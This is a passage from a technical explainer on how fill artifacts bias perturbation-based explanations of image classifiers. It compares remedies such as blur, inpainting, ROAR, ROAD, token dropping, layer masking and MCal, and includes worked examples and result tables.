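Bluecher and colleagues (2024) introduced the R-OMS score to compare fills by how reliable the classifier's output is on the edited images. Schlegel and Hänsch describe the score as the classifier's confidence in the reference class for the edited image. Fills that make the image implausible tend to lower this confidence more than plausible fills do.

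Suppose the same random masks hide half of each image, and the average confidence in the original class is 0.70 when the masked areas are filled with generated content and 0.15 when they are filled with black. If both fills hide the content completely, the lost evidence is the same, so the gap of 0.55 comes entirely from a difference in introduced evidence.

The score can't show which fill is neutral. If the average of f̄ is 0.60, the generated content added 0.10 and black removed 0.45. If it is 0.30, the generated content added 0.40 and black removed 0.15, so black is closer to neutral despite its much lower score.

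A blur too weak to hide the object also raises the R-OMS score, because it removes so little that the classifier stays confident. A green fill could score well on photographs of giraffes because it adds evidence for the right answer. A high R-OMS score is therefore useful only together with a check that the fill removes the content, such as classifying images made entirely of that fill.

### Put an upper limit on artifacts

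Brocki and Chung estimate how much of a drop in accuracy could be due to artifacts. They hide an increasing share of each image, once starting with the most important pixels and once with the least important, and plot the classifier's accuracy against the share hidden. F is the accumulated loss of accuracy, up to a chosen share n, when they hide the most important pixels first, and U is the same quantity when they hide the least important first.

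Each loss has a part due to missing information and a part due to artifacts:

F = F_I + F_A

U = U_I + U_A

Only F and U can be measured directly. If hiding information never improves accuracy, U_I is at least zero, so U_A can't exceed U. Hiding the least important pixels first therefore gives an upper limit on the effect of artifacts in that order. The limit may not hold when the most important pixels are hidden first, because they may form a different pattern and create stronger artifacts.

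Brocki and Chung estimate this difference by applying to each image a mask made for another, randomly chosen image. The mask keeps its pattern of hidden pixels but should no longer select important content. This didn't quite work at first because ImageNet objects are usually near the centre, where many masks overlap. Shifting each mask by 10 to 100 pixels in both directions brought the two accuracy curves much closer.

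With the shifted masks, both orders should remove about the same amount of information. The difference between their losses, Δ, is then roughly F_A − U_A. Since U_A is at most U,

F_A ≤ U + max(Δ, 0)

Brocki and Chung ignore negative values of Δ to keep the estimate cautious. For every map, they take U from squared SmoothGrad, which had the smallest loss of the methods tested. They also calculate Δ relative to squared SmoothGrad's borrowed masks. This makes the limit tighter.

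For example, if F = 12, U = 3 and Δ = 1, artifacts account for at most 4 of the 12 points, so the information part lies between 8 and 12.

The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a blurred fill and up to 20% of the pixels hidden. All values are multiplied by 100.

| Map | Loss F | Most that artifacts could explain | Information part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.8 | 0.4 | 3.4 to 3.8 |
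| Integrated Gradients | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 6.0 | 0.2 | 5.8 to 6.0 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 5.7 | 0.2 | 5.5 to 5.7 |
| Random | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 to 2.1 |

The ranges don't overlap, so artifacts of this size can't explain the ranking. When up to 40% of the pixels were hidden, the limits for the two SmoothGrad methods rose to 1.0 and their ranges overlapped, at 16.3 to 17.3 for SmoothGrad and 15.8 to 16.8 for the squared version. Beyond 40%, U increased too much for the limit to be useful. The results are also specific to blur. Uniform noise lowered accuracy fastest in both orders, so its limit would be looser.

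The random map has the highest limit, probably because scattered pixels create more artifacts than connected areas. A random map is therefore an imperfect control for a map with compact regions. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) addresses this with a third curve. It hides scattered pixels in random order, as in an ordinary random test, but only inside a region that Grad-CAM marks as important. Comparing this curve with the ordinary random one shows the effect of the region's content, and comparing it with Grad-CAM's own order shows how much the order and the scattering matter.

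Brocki and Chung compared their ranking with the cropping results. In both tests, all four methods beat random and SmoothGrad beat the plain gradient, but cropping clearly favoured squared SmoothGrad over the standard version. In an older test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), by contrast, squared SmoothGrad was the only one of the four to beat random. ROAR retrains the network on edited images, so it measures which pixels a new network can learn from, and these may differ from the pixels the original network used.

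The limit depends on two assumptions that can fail. The first is that hiding information doesn't improve accuracy. Hiding a distracting object can improve it, which makes the information part of U negative and allows the artifacts to exceed U. The second is that artifacts don't depend on the particular image, so a mask borrowed from another image creates about the same artifacts as the original one. A mask shaped like sunglasses loses much of its effect when it is moved from a face to a tree. The second assumption is wrong for an optimised mask, because the search fits the pattern to one image. Brocki and Chung exclude such adversarial artifacts. Their limit also applies to an attribution method over a whole dataset, not to a single map.

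### An example audit

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a "dog" probability of 0.92, and an optimised deletion mask with a grey fill highlights the dog's face and a patch of sky. The numbers in this audit are invented.

| Check | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a fully grey image | "Window screen" at 0.41 | Grey isn't neutral for this classifier |
| Hide only the face | "Dog" at 0.20 with grey, 0.25 with blur, 0.22 with noise | The fills agree that the face matters |
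| Hide only the sky | "Dog" at 0.55 with grey, 0.90 with blur, 0.88 with noise | Only grey makes the sky look important |
| Replace the sky with five other pieces of sky | "Dog" at 0.91 on average | The sky contributes almost nothing |
| Simplify the mask and hide both regions | "Dog" at 0.06 with grey, 0.23 with blur, 0.21 with noise | With the new fills, the effect is about that of the face alone |
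| Crop to the face | Area 0.12, probability 0.85, s = −1.96 | The face is strong evidence without any fill |
| Hide random patches in 1,000 photographs with grey | Average "window screen" probability rises from 0.001 to 0.030 | Grey adds evidence for that class in other images too |
| Measure the distance from the training data | Grey edit beyond 99% of ordinary photographs, blurred edit beyond 70% | The grey edit is much less familiar |
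| Compare R-OMS scores | 0.48 with grey, 0.66 with blur | Grey suppresses confidence more, though blur may leave some content |
| Apply Brocki and Chung's limit | Not applicable | The mask was optimised for this image |

If we estimate f̄ as 0.91, lost evidence accounts for 0.01 of the 0.37 drop recorded for the sky and the artifact accounts for 0.36, so the sky should be removed from the explanation. The face should stay, because hiding it lowers the probability by 0.67 to 0.72 with all three fills and the crop independently supports it. The exact size of that drop is less certain because all three fills leave the same face-shaped outline. Breaking up the outline, as Balasubramanian and Feizi did, would help show how much it affects the drop.

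## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

A better fill is the simplest remedy because it doesn't change the classifier. In the audit, blur and noise fills were enough to show that the result for the sky was false. Other remedies change the test, the classifier or its output, and usually need more access or more computing. A method that optimises its mask also needs the smoothness constraints and varied fills described earlier.

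### What does blur leave behind?

Blur removes fine detail but barely affects broad shapes. If an image has stripes that repeat every p pixels, a Gaussian blur with standard deviation σ multiplies their contrast by

exp(−2π²σ²/p²)

| Stripes repeat every | Contrast left with σ = 10 | Contrast left with σ = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 0.7% | Under 0.01% |
| 50 pixels | 45% | 21% |
| 100 pixels | 82% | 68% |

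A blur with σ = 10 removes fur and whiskers but keeps much of the contrast between a dark dog and a pale carpet. If the classifier uses that contrast, the recorded drop in its score is too small.

The strength of a blur also depends on the size of its kernel, the window over which it averages. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* used a blur with σ = 10 but a kernel only 21 pixels wide, and the subjects of the blurred images were still roughly recognisable. That kernel cuts the Gaussian off one standard deviation from its centre, so the blur spreads each pixel only about as far as a full Gaussian with σ = 5.6. A stronger blur hides more, but the fill then approaches a flat patch of the local average colour and can cause the same artifacts as other flat fills.

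### Early methods with generated content

Generative models can fill a region with realistic detail. Chang, Creager and colleagues used one in FIDO (Fill-In Drop-Out), introduced in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018). FIDO gives every pixel a probability of being dropped. According to *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021), it repeatedly samples a mask from these probabilities, fills in the dropped pixels, runs the classifier and uses the output to adjust the probabilities. The final probabilities form the attribution map. Gradient descent can't adjust mask values that are restricted to 0 and 1, so the search uses values in between.

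Chang and colleagues acknowledge that FIDO is limited by how well its generative model estimates what the hidden region could contain. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* argues that existing generative fills regularise the explanation too strongly, and replaces them with knockoffs, which are synthetic features that imitate the statistical relations among the real ones.

Agarwal and Nguyen added the inpainting network DeepFill to LIME and named the result LIME-G. They counted the top predictions for 100,000 edited images, 500 for each of 200 photographs. The predictions clustered in a few classes, such as "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze", with ordinary LIME but were spread almost evenly with LIME-G.

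The even spread is good evidence that LIME-G's fills don't push predictions towards the same puzzle-like classes. But it doesn't show that the fills removed the objects, because predictions would also vary if the inpainting network kept restoring them. In a second test, on 1,000 photographs, Agarwal and Nguyen compared maps made with 50 and 150 superpixels. They found that LIME-G's maps changed less than LIME's, and reported an improvement of about 200% on two of three similarity measures.

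### Removing seals from drone photographs

In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay. They outlined the detected seals with a segmentation model and painted ice or water over them with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The detector then found no seals in 36 of 44 photographs.

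The average confidence fell from 0.696 to 0.108. The paper reports 0.108 as the average for the eight photographs that still had detections, but that is below the study's detection threshold of 0.40. It is probably the average over all 44 photographs, with those without a detection counted as zero. The eight would then average about 0.59, so the detector was still fairly confident when it found a seal.

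The researchers also tried to replace the seals with boats. Stable Diffusion painted a plausible boat in only 20 of the 44 photographs, and the detector classified the boat as a seal in 10 of them, so a realistic fill could add evidence for the object it was supposed to replace. Two similar-looking edits could also give opposite results, with no detection for one and a confidence of 0.45 for the other.

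In another experiment, they placed the original seals on 15 generated backgrounds, making 660 images. The detector missed the seals in only 6.4% of the images overall, but in 31.8% of the beach scenes. It also labelled some clouds and studio objects as seals.

These experiments help identify what the detector confuses with a seal. But the main results don't include grey or blurred edits of the same photographs, so they can't show how much inpainting reduces artifacts.

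### LILI and the cost of realism

*Inpainting Insights* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. Its method, LILI (Leveraging Inpainting for Local Interpretability), replaces LIME's usual fill, the average colour of each segment, with content from LaMa. It can also widen each mask by a few pixels to cover traces of the object around the edge.

The table compares LILI with LIME and LIME-G on ImageNet photographs. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far the edited images' features are from those of real photographs, and the cropping score is Dabkowski and Gal's measure s. Lower is better for both. The next column shows how well the rankings of repeated explanations agree, with 1 for complete agreement. The last column shows how long one explanation takes.

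| Method | FID | Cropping score, original masks | Cropping score, best widening | Agreement | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.5 | −1.625 | Not applicable | 0.889 | 4.4 s |
| LIME-G | 56.5 | −1.637 | −1.744 (8 pixels) | 0.723 | 8.7 to 9.2 s |
| LILI | 6.7 | −1.766 | −1.816 (3 pixels) | 0.852 | 12.1 to 12.6 s |

LIME-G had a worse FID than the plain segment colour, so generated content isn't automatically more realistic. LILI's FID is much better, but a fill that restored the original photograph perfectly would get the best possible score without hiding anything.

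The cropping score is more relevant to the explanation. LILI's best average beat LIME's by 0.19, which corresponds to a crop about 17% smaller at the same class probability. The gain is modest, and the researchers chose the best of four mask widths on the same 100 photographs they used to measure it. Widening the masks by 8 pixels gave a worse score than not widening them.

LILI's explanations were slightly less stable than LIME's. The researchers suggest this is because LaMa's fill for a segment depends on which other segments are hidden, whereas LIME always fills a given segment with the same colour. Widened masks also overlap neighbouring segments, so hiding one segment removes part of another.

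Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion take far more computing time. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite five days on one A100 processor for 50,000 images, or about 8.6 seconds each. At that speed, the 1,000 edited images for one LIME explanation would take about 2.4 hours. The researchers recommend using the method selectively, for example to validate a model or investigate its failures.

### How does a generated fill restore or add objects?

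An inpainting model can restore an object because the mask missed part of it, as with the rose hips. It can also restore an object that the mask covers completely, because the surroundings make that object likely. For example, if a dog's face is masked but its body is visible, the model is likely to paint a dog's face.

This isn't necessarily a mistake if f̄ is the reference, but f̄ averages over many possible contents, and a single fill is only one of them. In the earlier example, the "dog" logit averaged 5 over the three possible contents. An inpainting model that always paints the most likely content will paint another dog's face and give a logit of 8. The recorded drop is then zero, although the region's evidence added 3 points.

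Averaging the scores over several sampled fills brings the result closer to f̄, if the model generating the fills produces each kind of content at the right frequency. Using ten fills per mask instead of one requires ten times as many classifier runs.

A generative network can also fill missing pixels with content that was not in the original image. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* shows an example in which the network added new patterns to the body of a dog in a small photograph. These fills became less reliable when a large part of the image was missing.

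The fill that Picard and colleagues fit to each network does not add recognisable objects to the photograph, but it can still interact with the visible part.

### Retraining for the test

An alternative to finding a better fill is to train the classifier on filled images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) do this with ROAR in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They rank the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method, replace the top-ranked ones with the average colour, and train a new network on the modified training images. If the new network's accuracy is low, the method has probably found pixels with important information.

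Their control experiment replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on complete images, where its accuracy was 76.7%, was right on only 0.5% of the edited ones. Networks trained on the edited images reached 63.5%, so the remaining pixels still contained a lot of information that the original network couldn't use in that form. The new networks could also learn to use different evidence, so the 63-point gap doesn't measure artifacts alone.

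Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four depended on the class. They removed the other 12 first, which they treat as the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but when they retrained the model, it didn't fall until they had removed all 12.

They attribute the early drop to an error in the test without retraining. But all 16 features shared a random disturbance, and a linear model can use the 12 features that are uninformative on their own to cancel it. Suppose x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, where z determines the class and η is the disturbance. On its own, x₂ contains no information about the class, but x₁ − x₂ recovers z. A model that uses this difference depends on x₂, and removing x₂ brings the disturbance back. With the 12 features removed from the full data set, a retrained model could still cancel the disturbance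 by comparing the remaining four with each other. ROAR can therefore miss features that the original model used.

The method also requires a lot of computation. The study tested 18 ways of ranking pixels at five levels of removal on three datasets and trained five networks for each combination, which implies 1,350 training runs. The ResNet-50 in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* took about 20 hours to train on four V100 processors. At that speed, the 450 ImageNet runs would take just over a year on the same hardware.

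### Hiding the shape of the mask

Retraining can make one artifact worse, because the new network can learn to predict the class from the mask itself. Rong, Leemann and colleagues measured this in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone. With masks from one attribution method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for complete images.

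They describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the edited image E, the mask M and the class C,

I(E; C) = I(E; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | E)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the visible pixels, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third is the information the mask would still add to the edited image. With a flat fill, anyone can work out the mask from the edited image, so the third term is zero and all the information in the mask affects the result. If the fill conceals the mask, the last two terms nearly cancel.

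Their remedy, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), uses a fill called noisy linear imputation. It estimates each hidden pixel from its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours are 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and the diagonal ones are 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the estimate is

2.2/6 + 2.4/12 = 0.57

ROAD then adds noise with σ = 0.1, so that a network can't recognise filled pixels by their exact relation to their neighbours.

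If neighbouring pixels are both hidden, the method solves for them together. Suppose the right-hand neighbour, previously 0.7, is now an unknown value y, and the other pixels around it give the second equation:

x = 0.45 + y/6

y = 0.55 + x/6

The solution is x = 0.56 and y = 0.64. Larger regions work the same way, with one equation per hidden pixel.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after hiding the most important pixels according to Integrated Gradients, averaged over noisy copies.

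| Pixels hidden | Average colour, original network | Average colour, retrained | Linear fill, original network | Linear fill, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.1% | 74.9% | 67.7% | 69.7% |
| 50% | 14.7% | 75.0% | 45.6% | 67.5% |
| 90% | 10.9% | 65.2% | 24.6% | 60.4% |

With the average colour, the retrained networks were as accurate with 50% of the pixels hidden as with 10%, as we would expect if they were using the mask itself to classify the images. With the linear fill and 10% of the pixels hidden, retraining changed accuracy by only 2 points, so the fill had caused little disturbance. At 50%, the difference was 22 points.

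Rong and colleagues conclude that ROAD makes retraining unnecessary. This is reasonable for ranking attribution methods, but accuracies with and without retraining still differ greatly when much of the image is hidden. ROAD raised the correlation between the rankings with and without retraining from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were hidden first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important were hidden first. Without retraining, it also raised the correlation between these two orders from 0.01 to 0.58, but their agreement fell slightly on Food-101, a dataset of larger photographs.

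Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR. ROAD needs only the classifier's outputs, so it is a much more practical default.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAD, like ROAR, has a persistent "blurriness bias". Blurring a map adds no information about the classifier, so any improvement in its score from blurring alone would come from the test. ROAD may have this bias because its linear fill can reconstruct isolated pixels well but not large connected regions. Scattered pixels would then seem less important because the fill has restored them.

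### Training a classifier on masked images

Training a single network on randomly masked images takes less compute than ROAR, because that network can then evaluate every attribution method and mask size. In principle, the network can learn the right quantity, which is the probability of each class given the visible part of the image, because its training images include many with similar visible content but different hidden content. The shapes of random masks also contain no information about the class.

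A ResNet-50 trained with half the patches blacked out was far less sensitive to black patches. Training it took one run of about 20 hours on four processors. But this network is a different classifier from the one that needed explaining and may rely on different evidence. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* raises the same objection to ROAR. The objection doesn't apply if the developer deploys the network trained on masked images.

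The training may also not prepare a network for a new kind of mask. Balasubramanian and Feizi's network was trained on grey patches, but it still seemed to use the outline of hidden sunglasses.

### Removing patches inside a vision transformer

A vision transformer can leave out part of an image without filling it in. Each patch's token also encodes the patch's position, and the later layers accept any number of tokens, so a program can drop the tokens for the hidden patches before those layers.

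Dropping the tokens of missing patches from a transformer requires access to the model's code and weights but no retraining. It also saves computation, because each attention layer compares every token with every other. Dropping half the tokens cuts these comparisons to about a quarter. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, retraining the transformer with dropped tokens barely changed its behaviour, which suggests that it already handled missing patches well.

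Attention masking has the same purpose but keeps the tokens in place. An attention layer combines tokens using weights from a softmax. If three tokens have attention scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Masking the second token sets its score to minus infinity, which changes the weights to 0.88, 0 and 0.12, so the hidden patch contributes nothing.

In the deletion test of the breast MRI study, attention masking separated good maps from random ones much better than black fill did. Poolpol and colleagues also used attention masking for the insertion test, where Grad-CAM scored 0.637 and a random map 0.505. Even with fill artifacts removed, which explanation method did best in the deletion test depended on how they scored it. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied over the whole curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly better over the first 30% of steps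 (0.110 against 0.117, where lower is better).

Both techniques have limits. The remaining tokens keep their positions, so the network could still infer the outline of a missing object. Neither technique can remove a region smaller than one patch, so a patch that is only partly masked has to be removed or kept whole. Dropping tokens also doesn't work with masks optimised by gradient descent, because these need values between 0 and 1.

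Built-in support for missing data can increase missingness bias. Sridhar and colleagues found this on two medical datasets with XGBoost, a decision-tree program for tables that accepts missing values directly.

### Layer masking in convolutional networks

Convolutional networks can't drop patches because their filters need a complete grid. Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking carries the mask through the network and corrects the values near its border at each layer, so the filters don't respond to an artificial edge. In the tests described earlier, it preserved far more accuracy than grey fill when random patches were missing. It also reduced the influence of the mask's outline, which changing the fill colour can't do.

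Layer masking doesn't require retraining, so it explains the network with its original weights. But it needs access to the internal layers, and a programmer has to adapt it to each architecture.

### Correcting the outputs with MCal

All of these model changes are impossible if a company provides only the outputs of its classifier. MCal, which Sridhar and colleagues propose, leaves the classifier unchanged and corrects its logits:

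corrected logits = Wz + b

Here z is the list of original logits, W is a square table of weights and b is a list of constants. To fit W and b, the researchers mask many images and train the correction to predict the class the classifier gave each unmasked image. They use cross-entropy, a standard training objective that penalises giving that class a low probability.

Suppose a classifier gives a masked brain scan a "healthy" logit of 2 and a "tumour" logit of 1, so the tumour probability is 0.27. If masking typically lowers the "tumour" logit by 1.5 relative to "healthy", MCal can add 1.5 back, which raises the probability to 0.62. This could correct the earlier case, where the classifier labelled a scan "healthy" although the tumour remained visible.

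In the researchers' tests of different training set sizes, fitting the correction took five seconds or less once the logits were available. The correction grows from 20 parameters for four classes to 1,001,000 for 1,000 classes, where it needs many more images or a simpler form of W. The researchers also recommend fitting a separate correction for each share of the image hidden, because the bias changes with that share.

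The evaluation of MCal uses the KL measure of class frequencies. Retraining did best on the brain scans, with a divergence of only 0.00067. On three tabular medical datasets, retraining left a divergence of 0.0056 to 0.0066, while MCal reached 0.00002 on one of them. MCal succeeds partly because it uses separate corrections for different amounts of masking. With one correction for all amounts, it typically did worse than retraining.

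### Does MCal hide a real loss of evidence?

MCal's training target seems wrong at first because it is still "tumour" when a mask covers the entire tumour, even though the visible part may contain no evidence for it.

Cross-entropy partly solves this problem. In the earlier example of 100 scans, the best prediction for the 80 that look the same after masking is a tumour probability of 0.375, which equals f̄. A well-fitted correction can therefore reflect the lost evidence.

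But the target is a class label, not a probability. If the classifier gives every scan in a group a tumour probability of 0.6, all the labels are "tumour", so the best corrected probability is 1, while f̄ is 0.6. Hiding an irrelevant region would then appear to raise the probability by 0.4. Using the original probabilities as targets would avoid this error.

MCal also receives only the logits, so it applies the same correction to two masked scans with the same logits, even if the tumour is still visible in one and the mask hides it in the other. A correction that fixes the prediction for the first scan may then conceal a real loss of evidence in the second.

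The evaluation can't rule this out. Sridhar and colleagues report that the regions chosen by LIME and SHAP preserved the prediction better after correction. But the training pushes masked images towards their original predictions, which should improve this measure even for a poor map. Hiding the most important regions also had less effect after correction, which they interpret as robustness, but it could also mean that the correction conceals the loss of evidence. The KL measure has a similar weakness, because even an ideal classifier's label frequencies can change when a mask hides real evidence.

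MCal improved accuracy on masked inputs at every level of masking, which is better evidence that it corrects real errors. Its effect on explanations is less certain. A useful test would compare corrected scores on scans where the tumour is known to be visible with those on scans where the mask covers it.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) address a related problem in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 70% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. According to Sridhar and colleagues, the paper focuses on errors in confidence caused by the edits, not on a systematic shift towards certain classes.

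Overconfidence and wrong labels on masked images can need different corrections. Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate a classifier, divides all the logits by the same positive number. This can reduce overconfidence, but it can't change which class scores highest, so a masked scan that the classifier wrongly labels "healthy" would keep that label.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Access needed | Cost | Artifact reduced | Artifact or limit left |
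|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong blur | Classifier outputs | Very low | Sharp colour steps and noise textures | Broad shapes and colours of the hidden content |
| Inpainting with widened masks | Classifier outputs and an inpainting model | About 12 seconds per explanation with LaMa; possibly hours with a diffusion model | Flat patches, hard edges and grid patterns | Restored or newly painted objects |
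| Fill fitted to one network | Internal features | One search per network | Evidence in the complete fill image | Borders and interactions with visible content |
| ROAR | Training data and a way to train new networks | Often hundreds of training runs | The network's unfamiliarity with the fill | Class information in the mask; tests a new network |
| ROAD | Classifier outputs | About 33 seconds per attribution method on CIFAR-10 | Visible mask shapes and unfamiliar fills | Poor fills for large regions; a bias related to blurriness |
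| Training on masked images | Training data and a way to train the network | One training run, about 20 hours on four processors for a ResNet-50 | Sensitivity to the masks used in training | New mask shapes; may explain a different classifier |
| Dropping tokens or masking attention | Internals of a vision transformer | No retraining; dropping tokens saves computation | Colour, texture and edges of the fill | The position and outline of the gap; coarse patches |
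| Layer masking | Internals of a convolutional network | Programming for each architecture | Fill colour, edges and much of the outline's effect | Possibly some information in the mask's shape |
| MCal | Logits for complete and masked images | Seconds of fitting, plus the classifier runs | Average shifts towards certain classes | Artifacts specific to one image or region; possible concealment of lost evidence |
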